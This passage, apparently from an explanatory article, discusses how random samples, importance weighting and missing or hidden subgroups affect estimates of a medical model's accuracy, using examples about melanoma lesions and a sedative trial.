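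A random sample doesn't guarantee this without the correction. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, only two of 101 lesions have an unusual shape, and one of those two is the only melanoma. The hospital diagnoses 50 lesions chosen at random and gives each of the other 51 the diagnosis of the most similar lesion in the sample. On average, it predicts half as many melanomas as there are among those 51, because it predicts none when the sample contains neither unusual lesion.

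The guarantee covers totals and averages. Zhang and colleagues leave unbiased predictions for individual members to future work, so their method can estimate how many melanomas to expect in a region but can't guarantee that a particular patient's result is right. The guarantee also applies only to the population the sample came from, so a clinic that changes its cameras or patients will need a new sample.

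### Missing groups and hidden factors

If a group has no chance of entering the development data, its weight would have to be infinite. Suppose the archive contains nobody from B, and the model is wrong about 5% of A. The error rate in production is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × e_B

where e_B is the error rate on B. The result lies between 4% and 24%, and more data from A won't narrow that range. Some people would assume that the model does about as well on B as on the most similar members of A. That may be reasonable for a new make of camera, but it would be reckless for a disease that the model has no label for. Unlabelled photographs from the clinics can at least show that B exists, provided that its members look different.

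Selection on a hidden factor leaves no such trace. In the sedative example, every weight based on age, body weight and pulse equals 1, so the weighted accuracy is still 95% while the true accuracy is 50%. If the trial had included a few carriers of the gene variant and recorded each person's chance of selection, weighting people by the inverse of that chance would have given the right figure, even without a record of the gene. But the trial excluded every carrier, so their chance of selection was zero, which has no inverse.

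A random sample of treated patients would reveal the model's low accuracy but wouldn't fix the model. The hospital could fix it only by discovering the gene and testing for it.
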